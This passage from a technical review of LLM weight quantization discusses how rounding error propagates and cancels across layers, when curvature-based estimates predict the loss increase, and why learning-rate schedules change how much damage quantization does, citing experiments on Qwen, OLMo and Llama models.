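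The squared terms correspond to Hessian entries that link weights in the same layer, and the cross terms to entries that link weights in different layers. Methods that quantize one layer at a time omit the cross terms, and those that use XᵀX also omit the effect of later layers on the squared terms.

### Trained and random models

Chen and colleagues ran each model and its NVFP4 copy on the same text and measured the difference between their hidden states after every block. They used round-to-nearest and left the embedding and unembedding layers at 16 bits. Trained and randomly initialized models had almost the same relative weight error, but their hidden-state errors differed greatly. After the last of Qwen3-32B's 64 blocks, the error vector was 5.5 times as long in the random model as in the trained one, and 6.7 times as long relative to the hidden state. Other models showed similar gaps.

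| Model | Final relative error, random model compared with trained |
|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 7.9 times |
| Qwen3-32B | 6.7 times |
| OLMo3-32B | 5.9 times |
| Gemma3-4B | 4.0 times |
| OLMo3-7B | 3.7 times |

To see how the gap arises, let a be the error a block inherits and b the error in its update. The error after the block is a + b, and its squared length is

‖a + b‖² = ‖a‖² + ‖b‖² + 2aᵀb

The last term depends on the angle between the two errors. At a right angle it is zero, and the squared lengths add. If b points partly against a, the term is negative and slows the growth. Even slight opposition can stop the growth. If a has length 4 and b has length 1, a cosine of −0.125 gives a squared length of 16 + 1 − 1 = 16, so the error does not grow.

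In the random Qwen3-32B, the two errors were almost exactly at right angles, and the last term did not exceed 0.16% of ‖b‖² in any block. In the trained model, the last term was negative in most blocks, and it cancelled 50.2% of the total ‖b‖² over the first 48 blocks. The relative error grew even more slowly because the updates also lengthened the hidden state. Over all 64 blocks, the opposition between the two errors cancelled 63.4% of the relative error that the updates would otherwise have added, and the longer hidden state cancelled another 18.4%.

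Chen and colleagues tested whether the error grows slowly because each block's update error opposes the inherited error. In blocks 17 to 48 of Qwen3-32B, they changed the direction of each update error but kept its length. Making the update error perpendicular to the inherited error raised the final relative error 2.94-fold. Reversing it wherever the two errors opposed each other raised the final relative error 8.41-fold. The first result better measures the effect of opposition, because reversal also makes the errors reinforce each other. Both changes sharply increased the KL divergence from the original model.

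Part of the increase was indirect, because removing the opposition left later blocks with a larger inherited error, which led them to make larger errors of their own. The total error their updates added rose 4.3-fold. The same test on Qwen3-8B raised the squared relative error 4.8-fold, which means the error's relative length rose about 2.2-fold.

### Where the opposition comes from

An update error has two parts. One is the error that a block's rounded weights would cause if the block's input were exact. The other is the block's response to the inherited error, which is the error already in its input. In Qwen3-32B the two parts were similar in length, but the response accounted for 99.9% of the update error's opposition to the inherited error. The part caused directly by rounding was nearly at right angles to the inherited error in every block, with a cosine within 0.02 of zero.

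In the hidden state, rounding errors from different blocks are almost unrelated, and the cross terms between them average close to zero. The opposition arises because later blocks respond to an earlier error by partly undoing it. This response lowers the Hessian's curvature for the earlier layer's own weights.

However, Chen and colleagues' figures imply that the inherited error passes through a typical block with little change in length, and that most of the growth comes from newly rounded weights. This assumes that the two parts of the update error are roughly at right angles to each other, in which case the response accounts for about 0.59 of ‖b‖² and the opposition removes about 0.50.

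In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2025) found that each layer's update in unquantized models tends to partly reverse the previous layer's update, with an average cosine of about −0.2 between the two. The effect is strongest in the first two thirds of the layers. They suggest that the reversed information may be useful only briefly, or that deleting it frees capacity for something else. A layer that partly reverses the previous update would also reverse part of any error in that update.

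The inherited and update errors come to oppose each other during training. In OLMo3-7B and two Pythia models, the cosine between them was near zero at the start and negative in most blocks by the end. Chen and colleagues leave open whether the randomness of training causes this.

Opposition is a property of the trained model, and it limits the damage from round-to-nearest, GPTQ and AWQ alike. On Qwen3-4B, its pattern across the blocks was almost identical for all three methods, with correlations above 0.998, although their effects on the output differed. Opposition therefore does not explain why one quantizer beats another.

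### The output layer

The error that remains after the last block mostly changes the hidden state's direction. Across three datasets, quantization turned the final hidden state of Qwen3-32B by an average of 12.5°. The unembedding layer computes a token's score by multiplying the hidden state by a vector for that token, so the score depends on the angle between them. This angle changed by only 0.159° on average. In a space with 5,120 dimensions, a turn in a random direction barely affects the angle to any one fixed vector. The theory predicts a change in angle about 90 times smaller than the turn, and Chen and colleagues measured a factor of 79.

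That comparison makes the output look more stable than it is. In 5,120 dimensions, the angles between random vectors and the hidden state average 90°, with a standard deviation of about 0.8°. A change of 0.159° is therefore about a fifth of the typical difference between the angles of unrelated tokens.

The scores of the most likely tokens tend to change by the smallest percentage. For a small turn, the relative change in a token's score is proportional to the tangent of its angle to the hidden state. By this formula, the 12.5° turn would change the score of a token at 60° by about 0.4% and that of a token at 85° by about 2.8%. High-scoring tokens tend to have smaller angles, and they hold most of the probability.

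The pattern held in six Qwen, OLMo and Gemma models, where the average turn ranged from 5.8° to 21.7°. Both the pattern and the opposition between errors also appeared in OLMoE, a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its weights for each token. The loss increase, averaged over three datasets, was 0.006 nats for OLMo3-32B and 0.017 nats for Qwen3-8B.

### Errors that keep growing

Arai and Ichikawa rounded the weights in only the first 10 blocks of Llama-2-7B and left the rest at full precision. The squared error grew roughly exponentially across the rounded blocks and kept growing in the unrounded ones after them. This happened at 2, 3 and 4 bits.

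Arai and Ichikawa measured absolute error, so their result is compatible with that of Chen and colleagues. The norms of hidden states tend to increase with depth, so absolute error can grow while relative error stays the same. In the trained Qwen3-32B, relative error stopped rising in the later blocks.

Theory gives only a worst case for how much the error grows. *Activation Sensitivity as a Unifying Principle for Post-Training Quantization* (2026) bounds the error by assuming that each block multiplies an inherited error by up to 1 + K, where K is the most the block's update can magnify a change in its input. If K is 0.1, an error from the first of 32 blocks could grow 19-fold. The bound adds the magnitudes of the errors, so it ignores cancellation. Arai and Ichikawa's proof that error must grow exponentially under certain conditions is unsound because it uses the maximum amount a layer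 can amplify an error as the minimum.

Their method, Quantization Error Propagation (QEP), makes each layer compensate for errors from earlier ones. Instead of using the same inputs for both sets of weights, as layer output error does, QEP compares the original weights on the original inputs X with the rounded weights on the inputs X̂ that the quantized model supplies:

‖XWᵀ − X̂Ŵᵀ‖²

Quantization Error Propagation (QEP) adjusts a layer's weights to compensate for rounding error from earlier layers, then passes them to an existing quantizer. Suppose a weight of 0.8 multiplies an input of 1.0, and earlier rounding reduces that input to 0.9. The output falls from 0.8 to 0.72, but changing the weight to 0.889 restores it. With many inputs and tokens, QEP calculates the correction by linear regression, which removes only the part of the earlier error that the layer's current inputs can predict.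 By default, QEP applies half the correction because the full amount can overfit the calibration data.

The table shows perplexity on WikiText-2 for Llama-2-7B, with one scale per row unless it says otherwise.

| Quantizer | Bits | Without QEP | With QEP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Round-to-nearest | 4 | 6.12 | 6.02 |
| Round-to-nearest | 3 | 539.87 | 17.31 |
| GPTQ | 3 | 10.88 | 7.90 |
| QuIP | 3 | 12.05 | 6.15 |
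| GPTQ, groups of 32 | 2 | 12.02 | 9.25 |
| QuIP | 2 | 65.59 | 11.97 |
| Round-to-nearest | 2 | 17,784 | 97,153 |

With 3-bit round-to-nearest, QEP lowers the loss by 3.4 nats. Plain round-to-nearest already minimizes the weight error on an unchanged grid, so the improvement comes from making a layer's error offset the errors from earlier layers. The cross terms between these errors then have a sign that lowers the loss.

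Some of the other gains are less certain. The GPTQ baseline for Llama-3-8B has a perplexity of 148 at 4 bits but 64 at 3 bits, so something other than precision probably went wrong in the 4-bit run. At 2 bits with one scale per row, QEP often made round-to-nearest, GPTQ or AWQ worse, although most of these models were already useless. Arai and Ichikawa's proof that QEP never increases the output error leaves out products of rounding errors, which are not negligible at 2 bits. Zhou, Cao and colleagues (2026) argue in *From Signal Degradation to Computation Collapse* that compensation alone cannot repair models in which quantization has broken the computation itself.

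### Inputs that break low-bit models

Rounding raises the loss far more on some texts than on others. Chang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Why Do Some Inputs Break Low-Bit LLM Quantization?*, measured the loss increase separately for 10,000 web documents, using four models with 7 to 70 billion weights and several 3- and 4-bit methods. Different methods tended to cause large increases on the same documents. Across 50 pairs of quantized copies, each pair made from the same model, the average correlation between their loss increases was 0.82. The worst tenth of documents for one method typically included about two thirds of the worst tenth for another, compared with the one tenth expected by chance.

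At 3 bits, loss increased more for documents whose hidden states had smaller norms in the last block of the original model. The average correlation between norm and loss increase ranged from −0.66 to −0.80 across models, so the original model can be used to identify documents at risk. The direction of the correlation is surprising, because weight errors usually do more harm when they multiply large inputs.

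Chang and colleagues trace the effect to the RMSNorm before each MLP, the part of a block that processes each token separately. RMSNorm divides the hidden state by the root mean square of its entries, then multiplies each channel by a learned factor. In the last few layers, this factor is often smallest for the channels with the largest outliers.

Suppose two hidden states are (1, 1, 1, 7) and (1, 1, 1, 1), and RMSNorm's learned factors are 1, 1, 1 and 0.1. The first state is 3.6 times as long as the second. RMSNorm turns them into about (0.28, 0.28, 0.28, 0.19) and (1, 1, 1, 0.1), so the second is now 3.3 times as long as the first. Random weight errors in the next layer would therefore produce 11 times as much squared error for the second state. The block would also add that error to a shorter hidden state, so its relative effect would be even larger.

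In most upper layers, the size of the rescaled input had a correlation above 0.6 with the error in the MLP's output. Correlation does not establish cause, but Chang and colleagues also repaired parts of the quantized models. On the worst documents, a 3-bit copy of Mistral-Nemo-12B had a perplexity of 8.67, compared with 5.60 for the original. Restoring the weights of the last seven blocks to 16 bits lowered it only to 8.05, so most of the increase came from errors already present in the input to those blocks.

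Tests on the MLP's gates, which control how much of its other activations pass through, gave a similar result. In a 3-bit copy of Llama-3-8B, restoring the gates' original weights lowered perplexity from 11.02 to 10.45. Giving the gates the original model's inputs instead lowered it to 6.53, close to the original's 5.62. The comparison favors the second repair, because correct inputs also remove errors from every other weight that affects them.

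Correcting only some activations can make the model worse. When Chang and colleagues restored the activations that the gates multiply in the Mistral model, but not the gates themselves, perplexity rose from 8.67 to 12.49. Errors in the two sets of activations may have partly offset each other before the correction.

### Cancellation on average, amplification on some inputs

Cancellation slows the growth of error but doesn't stop it, and its strength varies with the input. Chen and colleagues found that opposition cancelled an average of 50.4% of the added relative error when they excluded positions where quantization changed the length of the hidden state by more than half in any block. Including those positions, which made up only 0.28% of the total across several models and datasets, reduced the average to 30.4%.

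Chen and colleagues' results also support the link between short hidden states and large errors. In the later blocks of Qwen3-32B, relative error grew faster on school maths problems than on web text. The updates were about equally long on both, but the hidden states were shorter on the maths problems, so the updates and their errors had more influence. When Chen and colleagues scaled down the updates on the maths problems to match their relative size on web text, the final squared relative error roughly halved, from 0.121 to 0.062. Without that change, quantization increased the loss by 0.040 nats on the maths problems, about twice as much as on web text.

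The length of the hidden-state error is also an average, and it can mislead. Zhou, Cao and colleagues (2026) found in *Quantization Degradation in Large Language Models* that errors can shrink, persist or grow between layers, and that larger models amplify them less. They also tested whether the ratio of signal to error could predict which of two models of different sizes would keep more of its task performance. When they added up signal and error over all layers and channels, the ratio predicted correctly in 47.7% of pairs, no better than chance. The ratio in a typical channel predicted correctly in about 88%.

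A quantized model has the same weight error on every input, but the curvature of the loss differs between inputs, so an error that barely raises the average loss can raise it sharply on a few documents. If the loss rose by 2 nats on 1% of documents and by 0.01 nats on the rest, the average increase would be only 0.03 nats, and two thirds of it would come from that 1%. The correlation of 0.82 between methods suggests that the same documents often remain at the greatest risk after a change of quantizer, even when the average loss increase is smaller.

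## When does the curvature estimate predict the loss increase, and when does it fail?

For one kind of error, average size is enough to predict the damage, provided each layer has its own conversion rate from error to perplexity. Malinovskii, Panferov and colleagues (2024), in *Pushing the Limits of Large Language Model Quantization via the Linearity Theorem*, showed that when errors are small,

expected perplexity ≈ original perplexity + α₁t₁² + α₂t₂² + … + α_L t_L²

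Each term corresponds to one weight matrix. The matrix's squared relative error, t², is the squared length of the error divided by the squared length of the weights. The constant α converts that error into perplexity and is the same for every quantizer.

The average error over the whole model can still be misleading, because the constant that relates squared error to perplexity increase differs between matrices. Suppose two matrices of equal size have constants of 10 and 90, and 4-bit rounding gives each a squared relative error of 0.01. Perplexity rises by 0.1 + 0.9 = 1.0. An extra bit roughly halves the rounding step and so quarters the squared error. Moving one bit per weight from the less sensitive matrix to the more sensitive one therefore changes their squared errors to 0.04 and 0.0025. The average error more than doubles, but the perplexity increase falls from 1.0 to 0.4 + 0.225 =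 0.625.

### Why size is enough for random errors

The proof applies the second-order estimate to perplexity under three assumptions: the trained weights are at a local minimum, perplexity changes smoothly around them, and the curvature within each matrix is the same in every direction, with no interactions between matrices. The first assumption removes the gradient term, but it is unnecessary if the errors average to zero.

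Curvature in real models is far from equal in every direction. If it were equal, GPTQ could never beat round-to-nearest on the same grid, because round-to-nearest already gives the smallest squared weight error. Malinovskii and colleagues support the assumption of equal curvature with plots of the Hessian for small samples of weights from OPT-125M. The large entries in these plots lie on the diagonal, but this does not show that the diagonal entries are equal.

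The formula works anyway, because the expected increase from random errors depends only on their squared length and the average eigenvalue. This gives the same sum over matrices, with

α = ½ × ‖W‖² × trace(H) / d

where H is the Hessian of perplexity for that matrix's d weights. (At a minimum, this is the Hessian of the loss multiplied by the perplexity.) Steep directions raise α, but every quantizer with random errors puts the same expected share of its error in them. The theorem is therefore the special case of the curvature explanation in which the error has no preferred direction. GPTQ deliberately gives its error a preferred direction, and Malinovskii and colleagues state that their theorem has no direct bearing on the objective it minimizes.

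Rotation brings rounding error closer to this case. HIGGS, the quantizer that Malinovskii and colleagues built on the theorem, multiplies each group of weights by a Hadamard matrix with random signs before rounding. This mixes each rounding error across the whole group, so the error has little systematic relation to the steep directions, though the curvature itself stays uneven. It also gives the weights nearly the same bell-shaped distribution in every group, so t² depends only on the grid and is known in advance. Rotation also shrinks outliers. According to Jokar, the largest value in a group of d can be about √d times the typical size before a random rotation, but only on the order of √(log d) times afterwards.

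### Testing the sum

Malinovskii and colleagues estimated each α by adding Gaussian noise of 15 sizes to one matrix at a time and fitting the rise in perplexity against t². They then predicted the perplexity of Llama-3.1-8B after HIGGS quantization at 2 to 8 bits. The predictions were close to the measured values above 3 bits but diverged from them below that.

This supports a slightly different claim from the local estimate, because the constants are estimated using noise of realistic size rather than the Hessian at the trained weights. They therefore partly account for how the curvature changes farther from those weights.

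The theorem also led to better quantizers. The table shows results for Llama-3.1-8B at an average of 3.25 bits per weight. The unquantized model had a perplexity of 5.61 in this test. NormalFloat is an unevenly spaced grid designed for weights with a bell-shaped distribution.

| Method | Perplexity, WikiText-2 | Loss increase (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| NormalFloat | 7.68 | 0.32 |
| GPTQ | 7.13 | 0.24 |
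| HIGGS, rounding weights in pairs | 7.11 | 0.24 |
| HIGGS, rounding weights in fours | 6.64 | 0.17 |
| HIGGS, different bits for different layers | 6.39 | 0.13 |

Rounding four weights together allows a grid with a smaller mean squared error for the same number of bits, and the loss falls as the theorem predicts. The method in the last row uses estimated layer constants to allocate bits across layers. It rounds weights in pairs at 2 to 4 bits, with an 8-bit option, so the fairest comparison is with the other version that rounds in pairs. Allocating bits this way cuts the loss increase by 45% at the same average number of bits.

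The direction of the error within a layer can still matter, even though HIGGS beats GPTQ here without controlling it. HIGGS has better grids than GPTQ's ordinary one, and GPTQ can use them too. On Llama-2-7B at about 3 bits, switching GPTQ to a HIGGS grid lowered perplexity from 5.78 to 5.56.

*BCJR-QAT* (Iyengar, 2026) reports perplexities for Llama-3.2-1B that allow a small test of whether damage is additive across layers. Quantizing only block 4 to 2 bits raised the loss by 0.052 nats, and quantizing only block 8 raised it by 0.061. Quantizing both raised it by 0.118, which is 4% more than the sum. The interaction between these two distant blocks is therefore small even at 2 bits. But the model has 16 blocks, which form 120 pairs, so small interactions could still add up when every block is quantized.

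### How far the quadratic shape extends

The second-order estimate treats the loss as quadratic around the trained weights. Researchers can check this by moving the weights in a random direction and measuring the loss at increasing distances. *Scaling laws for post-training quantized large language models* reports such measurements for the GPT-2, OPT, BLOOM, Llama 2 and Llama 3 families. In each family, the loss stays low near the trained weights, then rises faster than a quadratic, then levels off at a high value. Within a family, the loss tends to be flatter around the trained weights of larger models.

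The paper expresses distance as a signal-to-noise ratio in decibels:

signal-to-noise ratio = 20 × log₁₀(‖w‖ / ‖e‖)

Linear and quadratic approximations typically failed below 20 dB, that is, when the relative error exceeded 10%. Chen and colleagues found a relative error of about 9.5% (20.4 dB) for NVFP4, so ordinary 4-bit rounding is close to the point where these approximations fail.

Malinovskii and colleagues' predictions stayed accurate at larger quantization errors. At 3 bits, the best grid that rounds bell-shaped weights one at a time has a relative error of about 19%, or 14.6 dB. Grids that round several weights together do somewhat better, but no 3-bit grid can reach 20 dB on such weights. The constants that Malinovskii and colleagues fitted probably explain part of why their predictions held over a wider range, and the error at which predictions fail also varies by model.

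The same measurements show that the size of the error is a poor predictor of the loss increase across models. For a given number format, round-to-nearest had nearly the same signal-to-noise ratio across model families and sizes, but the resulting losses varied widely and much less predictably.

Round-to-nearest often increased the loss less than random noise of the same length, which agrees with the evidence that ordinary rounding does not favour steep directions. One likely reason is that the random noise had the same expected size for every weight in the model, whereas the rounding formats used a separate scale for each block of 16 to 128 weights, so blocks of small weights had small errors.

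### Why GPTQ helps most in a narrow range

In OPT-1.3B, GPTQ greatly improved the 3-bit model but only slightly improved the 6-, 4- and 2-bit models. This is because the loss rises abruptly, like a step, along both the round-to-nearest and GPTQ directions, but further out along the GPTQ direction.

Suppose loss rises sharply once relative error reaches 12% for round-to-nearest and 20% for GPTQ. If both methods have an error of 8%, both models still work well and GPTQ has little damage to prevent. At 16%, only the round-to-nearest model is past its threshold, so the gap in loss is large. At 40%, both models have failed. A comparison at one precision can therefore make GPTQ look essential or nearly useless. GPTQ's error is also somewhat larger in norm than round-to-nearest's, which further narrows the range where GPTQ helps.

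To predict these outcomes, the researchers trained a random forest, a statistical model that averages many decision trees, on 18 language models. They tested it on two others, MPT-7B and Pythia-1B, from families it had not seen. Its inputs were:

- the number of weights and the original loss
- the signal-to-noise ratio and loss after round-to-nearest
- the slope of the loss at the round-to-nearest weights
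- the precision, exponent bits and block size of the number format

The random forest predicted the loss after GPTQ with what the paper calls reasonable accuracy on both new models, based on plots of predicted against measured loss. This is evidence that the local shape of the loss carries over between model families. But one of the inputs is the measured loss of the round-to-nearest model, so the forest only has to predict how much GPTQ will reduce that loss. Anyone using it must first quantize the model with round-to-nearest and measure its loss.

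### Leaving the basin

Xu and colleagues studied the same limit by comparing GPTQ with quantization-aware fine-tuning, which continues training the model while rounding its weights at every step. They applied both methods to 11 GPT-2, OPT and Llama 2 models, using the same 128 text samples. GPTQ minimized each layer's output error, while fine-tuning minimized the whole model's loss.

Fine-tuning nearly always gave the lower loss, especially at 2, 3 and 4 bits. Its layer output errors were at least as large as those of round-to-nearest. A quantized model can therefore work well even if its individual layers no longer reproduce their original outputs, because changes in different layers can compensate for one another.

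Xu and colleagues then mapped the loss around the trained weights of OPT-125M. They define the basin radius as the distance from those weights at which the loss levels off. Inside this radius, a smaller or better-directed error usually means a lower loss. Outside it, the curvature at the trained weights no longer helps predict the loss.

| Precision | Round-to-nearest weights | Loss with GPTQ |
|---|---|---|
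| 8 and 6 bits | Inside the basin | Low |
| 4 bits | Near the edge | High |
| 3 and 2 bits | Outside | High |

At every precision, GPTQ's weights were further from the original weights than round-to-nearest's, but the loss rose less steeply along the path to them. At 8 and 6 bits, this flatter path ended inside the basin. At 3 and 2 bits, the path started out flat but still ended at a high loss, similar to round-to-nearest's.

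The fine-tuned weights were slightly further from the original weights than the round-to-nearest weights were, but their loss was much lower. At low precision they lay in a separate basin, and the loss rose and then fell along a straight line from the original weights to the fine-tuned ones. An estimate based on the slope and curvature at the original weights could not have located that basin.

The radius describes random directions, in which the loss rose at nearly the same rate each time. An error along a steep direction can raise the loss before it reaches that radius, while one along a flat direction can go further before the loss rises. Although this small model failed at 4 bits, current 4-bit models may still be inside their basins. Xu and colleagues used one scale for each matrix, which makes errors larger than using one for each group of 128 weights, and larger models tend to have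 flatter basins.

### Does GPTQ overlook a gradient?

The estimate also drops the gradient term. *First-Order Error Matters* argues that a gradient builds up as GPTQ corrects the weights not yet rounded, and proposes a method, FOEM, to offset it. FOEM estimates this gradient as the layer-input Hessian times the change in those weights, which gives the gradient of the layer output error, not of the model's loss. In practice, FOEM uses only a tenth of this gradient, which pulls the remaining weights slightly back towards their original values.

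At 3 bits, the change helped Llama-3-8B more on WikiText-2 than on C4. It lowered perplexity from 9.86 to 8.32 on WikiText-2, a loss reduction of 0.17 nats, and from 12.94 to 12.37 on C4, a reduction of 0.045 nats. At 4 bits, FOEM and GPTQ had the same perplexity on both datasets.

These gains don't show that GPTQ was missing a gradient. In the earlier two-weight example, GPTQ moves the first weight by +0.3 and corrects the second by −0.27. The gradient of the layer output error with respect to the second weight is then

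0.9 × 0.3 + 1 × (−0.27) = 0

GPTQ sets its correction to make this gradient zero. FOEM's formula counts only the movement of weights not yet rounded, so it includes the −0.27 but omits the 0.27 from the weight already rounded. At full strength, FOEM would cancel GPTQ's earlier corrections each time it rounds another column.

The test results are consistent with this reading. With the extra term at full strength, perplexity on WikiText-2 was 10.37, worse than GPTQ without the term. A weak pull towards the original weights probably helps for the same reason as damping: it limits corrections that overfit the calibration data. Whether the gradient of the model's own loss matters is a separate question, and Song and colleagues' 2-bit results remain better evidence that it can.

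### Negative curvature

At a minimum of the loss, the Hessian has no negative eigenvalues. Li and colleagues had already found negative eigenvalues in the original LLaMA-3-1B, and they also measured the Hessian while training the model with 1- to 4-bit weights. Positive and negative eigenvalues remained about equally common, but more of them moved close to zero as training went on. After 80,000 steps, 41% were within 0.001 of zero at 3 bits, 55% at 2 bits and 63% at 1 bit. The model had settled near a saddle point, where the gradient is small but the loss still falls in some directions.

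Negative curvature makes the average eigenvalue less informative. Suppose two directions have eigenvalues of +6 and −6. Their average is zero, so the estimate predicts no change in loss for a typical random error. But an error entirely in the first direction would raise the loss by three times its squared length, and an error entirely in the second would lower it by the same multiple. The layer-input Hessian cannot represent this cancellation because its eigenvalues are never negative.

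Li and colleagues also measured curvature at points along the line between the full-precision weights kept during training and their rounded values. The second-order estimate assumes that curvature is constant along this line.

| Precision | Largest eigenvalue at the full-precision weights | 40% of the way | At the rounded weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 bits | 7.1 | 8.1 | 7.1 |
| 3 bits | 6.2 | 7.7 | 6.4 |
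| 2 bits | 1.6 | 3.1 | 2.1 |
| 1 bit | 0.9 | 1.7 | 1.1 |

The values are magnitudes, averaged over repeated estimates. At 4 bits, the largest eigenvalue rises by only about 13% and then falls back. At 1 and 2 bits, it nearly doubles along the way, so an estimate that uses only the curvature at the starting point could be badly wrong.

These measurements are only indirect evidence about post-training quantization, because the models had trained with rounding for thousands of steps and the Hessian included the quantizer's learned step sizes. The largest eigenvalue can also change without a matching change in the curvature along the quantization error.

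### Lower layer output error, higher perplexity

Quantizers usually minimize layer output error because it takes little compute to calculate, but Iyengar's experiments show that reducing it further can make a model worse. He started from a 2-bit copy of OLMoE-1B-7B made with QTIP, a strong existing method, and trained one block at a time to reproduce the original block's outputs. The output error on held-out text fell by 17% to 20%, but perplexity on WikiText-2 rose from 9.09 to about 10.4, an increase in loss of 0.14 nats.

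Iyengar estimated the sampling uncertainty in the new perplexity at 0.21, so the change is probably not due to chance. Using four times as much calibration text lowered the output error by another 2.9%, but it left perplexity on WikiText-2 unchanged and made the result on C4 worse.

Training against the final predictions gave a better result on a different model. Iyengar quantized only block 4 of Llama-3.2-1B and trained the block's weights to reduce the KL divergence from the original model. Perplexity fell from 10.22 to 10.13, compared with 9.70 for the unquantized model. This removed about 16% of the loss increase caused by quantizing that block.

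The two experiments used different models and training settings, so they don't isolate the effect of the objective, though Iyengar interprets them that way. The OLMoE runs used a schedule that also failed to improve Llama-3.2-1B, even when the objective was KL divergence. The successful Llama run used a modified schedule. The OLMoE result still shows that output error and perplexity can move in opposite directions, whatever the cause.

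### Missing the most sensitive part

A related problem is deciding which parts of a model need more bits. Li compared three ways of ranking the 17 matrices that Huginn-3.5B reuses on every pass through its loop. The most direct was to quantize one matrix at a time to 4 bits and count how often the model's top prediction changed. The other two required less compute. One used the trace of the layer-input Hessian, and the other used random-direction gain, which measures how much a small random change in a matrix's input changes its output.

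In the direct test, the most sensitive matrix was the adapter, which feeds the model's current state into the next pass. Quantizing it changed 11.8% of predictions, compared with 5.1% for the next most sensitive matrix. The trace ranked the adapter third, behind two matrices whose quantization changed 4.4% and 4.1% of predictions. Random-direction gain ranked it last.

Neither the trace nor random-direction gain accounts for how an adapter's error feeds back into later passes through the loop. When Li removed the accumulated error from the state before each pass, a model with one scale per row in its adapter agreed with the original's top prediction 69.2% of the time, up from 10.4%. The trace also leaves out the size of the rounding error, and random-direction gain disturbs a matrix's inputs rather than its weights. The Hessian of the model's loss would include every pass, so the failure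 is evidence against these two substitutes rather than against curvature in general.

Li also compared two changes of exactly equal length to the adapter's weights. One was a random change built from four directions. The other had the same form but was learned by briefly training on school maths problems, then rescaled to the same length. The random change left 71.8% of top predictions unchanged, while the learned change left 13.4%. In the core of the model, the figures were 95.8% and 77.8%. Neither change came from rounding weights, but the experiment fixes size and varies direction, which comparisons between quantizers rarely do.

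### Evidence from low-rank compression

In *Cross-Layer Subspace Coupling for LLM Compression* (Khilar, 2026), layer output error predicted the loss increase much better than weight error did. The study tested low-rank compression, which replaces a matrix with a product of smaller ones instead of rounding its weights. It compressed the attention output matrices of Pythia-1.4B to a quarter of their full rank. One method's weight error was 37% lower than that of a layer-by-layer baseline, but it raised perplexity from 11.8 to 159, while the baseline raised it to 50.

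Across nine configurations, perplexity had a rank correlation of +0.97 with layer output error and −0.43 with weight error. Configurations that stayed closer to the original weights therefore tended to have higher perplexity. Most of the configurations were variants of one method, so both correlations are less certain than they would be if the nine were independent.

The 37% figure also needs care because its baseline must have been a restricted version of the singular value decomposition. The standard version already gives the smallest possible weight error for any given rank. The perplexity comparison used a different baseline, which chose the directions to keep using calibration data. Khilar also warns against applying the conclusions to quantization.

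Khilar's result is compatible with Iyengar's. The compression methods Khilar compared differed in output error by factors of three or more, and differences that large were easy to see in perplexity. Iyengar reduced an already low output error by a fifth. When the reduction is that small, its effect on later layers can outweigh the improvement within a layer.

### Which measure works where

| Predictor | Where it holds | Evidence |
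|---|---|---|
| Average weight error of the whole model | Random errors in one model, if every layer has about the same relative error | Follows from the theorem of Malinovskii and colleagues. It fails across models and when bits vary by layer |
| Relative weight error times a fitted constant for each layer | Random or rotated errors above about 3 bits | Predicted and measured perplexity agreed on Llama-3.1-8B |
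| Second-order estimate at the trained weights | Small errors inside the basin, up to a relative error of roughly 10% | Loss measured along random directions in five model families. Xu and colleagues found GPTQ's flatter path useful at 8 and 6 bits in OPT-125M |
| Layer output error | Large differences between methods, while errors stay small enough | GPTQ usually beats round-to-nearest, but a reduction of 17% to 20% raised perplexity in Iyengar's 2-bit test |
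| Trace of the layer-input Hessian | A rough first ranking of layers | It ranked the most sensitive of 17 matrices third in Li's looped model |
| Random-direction gain | No reliable range shown | It ranked the same matrix last |
| Local loss profile plus the measured round-to-nearest loss | Predicting the result of GPTQ for models of up to 13 billion weights | Reasonable accuracy on two models from new families |

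## Why do some trained models lose more than others from the same rounding?

Rounding to a given format changes the weights of most models by about the same relative amount, yet it increases the loss of some models far more than others. Part of the difference comes from training, particularly the learning rate, which controls how far the weights move at each training step.

Developers usually change the learning rate on a fixed schedule. A cosine schedule raises it to a peak in a short warm-up, then lowers it along a smooth curve until training ends. A warmup-stable-decay schedule holds the peak rate for most of the run and lowers it quickly in a final phase. The lower rate makes the final weight updates smaller, which lets the weights settle and lowers the loss.

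Catalan-Tatjer and colleagues tracked how the damage from quantization changed during the training of six open model families: OLMo, OLMo2, SmolLM3, Apertus, OpenSci and Amber. The models had up to 32 billion weights and trained on up to 15 trillion tokens. The researchers used GPTQ to quantize hundreds of intermediate checkpoints to 3 and 4 bits.

SmolLM3 was trained at a constant learning rate for about 10 trillion tokens. During that phase, the loss increase from rounding grew early on and then stayed nearly level. When the learning rate fell, the unrounded model's loss improved, but the increase from rounding rose far above any earlier level. OpenSci showed the same pattern. OLMo2 used a slow cosine decay followed by a short, steep linear one, and its loss increase from rounding rose slowly during the cosine decay and sharply during the linear one.

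Two model families were less regular. In Amber, the damage from 4-bit quantization rose sharply after a brief spike in the model's loss before quantization. In Apertus, the damage was large and fluctuated from the start, possibly because of numerical problems. In both families, the damage still grew as the learning rate fell.

Open models differ in many ways at once, so Catalan-Tatjer and colleagues also trained their own models with 160 million weights. They held the learning rate constant for up to 100 billion tokens and started separate learning-rate decays at several points, the earliest at 12 billion. Rounding did similar damage after each decay, even though the longest run used about eight times as much data as the shortest.

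The peak learning rate also mattered. Models trained with peaks of 0.001 and 0.003 had similar losses before quantization, but the one trained at the higher rate degraded less at both 3 and 4 bits. A 7-billion-weight OLMo2 model trained on 300 billion tokens showed the same trend.

### Closer to the original, but with a higher loss

The most direct evidence that error size can mislead comes from four of these small models, each trained at a different learning rate. Catalan-Tatjer and colleagues mapped each model's loss on a plane through its final weights, its weights 2,000 steps earlier and its 4-bit weights. With lower learning rates, the quantized weights were closer to the original ones but had a higher loss, so ranking the models by the size of the error would put them in the wrong order. The effect was stronger at 3 bits.

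The second-order estimate can explain this if curvature rises faster than the squared error falls. An error half as long causes a larger loss increase only if the curvature along it is more than four times as large.

Weight scale may explain part of the difference in how far rounding moves each model's weights. Transformers normalize their activations, so enlarging the weights in some layers doesn't change the model's output. If higher learning rates produce larger weights, rounding will move those weights farther and the loss will curve less around them, even if nothing else has changed. These two effects cancel out, as they did for the rescaled weights discussed with HeRo-Q, so scale cannot explain the difference in loss.

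A later experiment removes most of this ambiguity. In *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting*, Watts, Li and colleagues (2026) added random noise to models with 60 million weights, setting the noise's length in each layer to a fixed fraction of the length of that layer's weights. The same relative noise raised the loss less in models trained at higher peak learning rates. Random noise has no preferred direction, so the models must differ in how steeply the loss rises around their weights, averaged over all directions.

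### Why curvature rises when the learning rate falls

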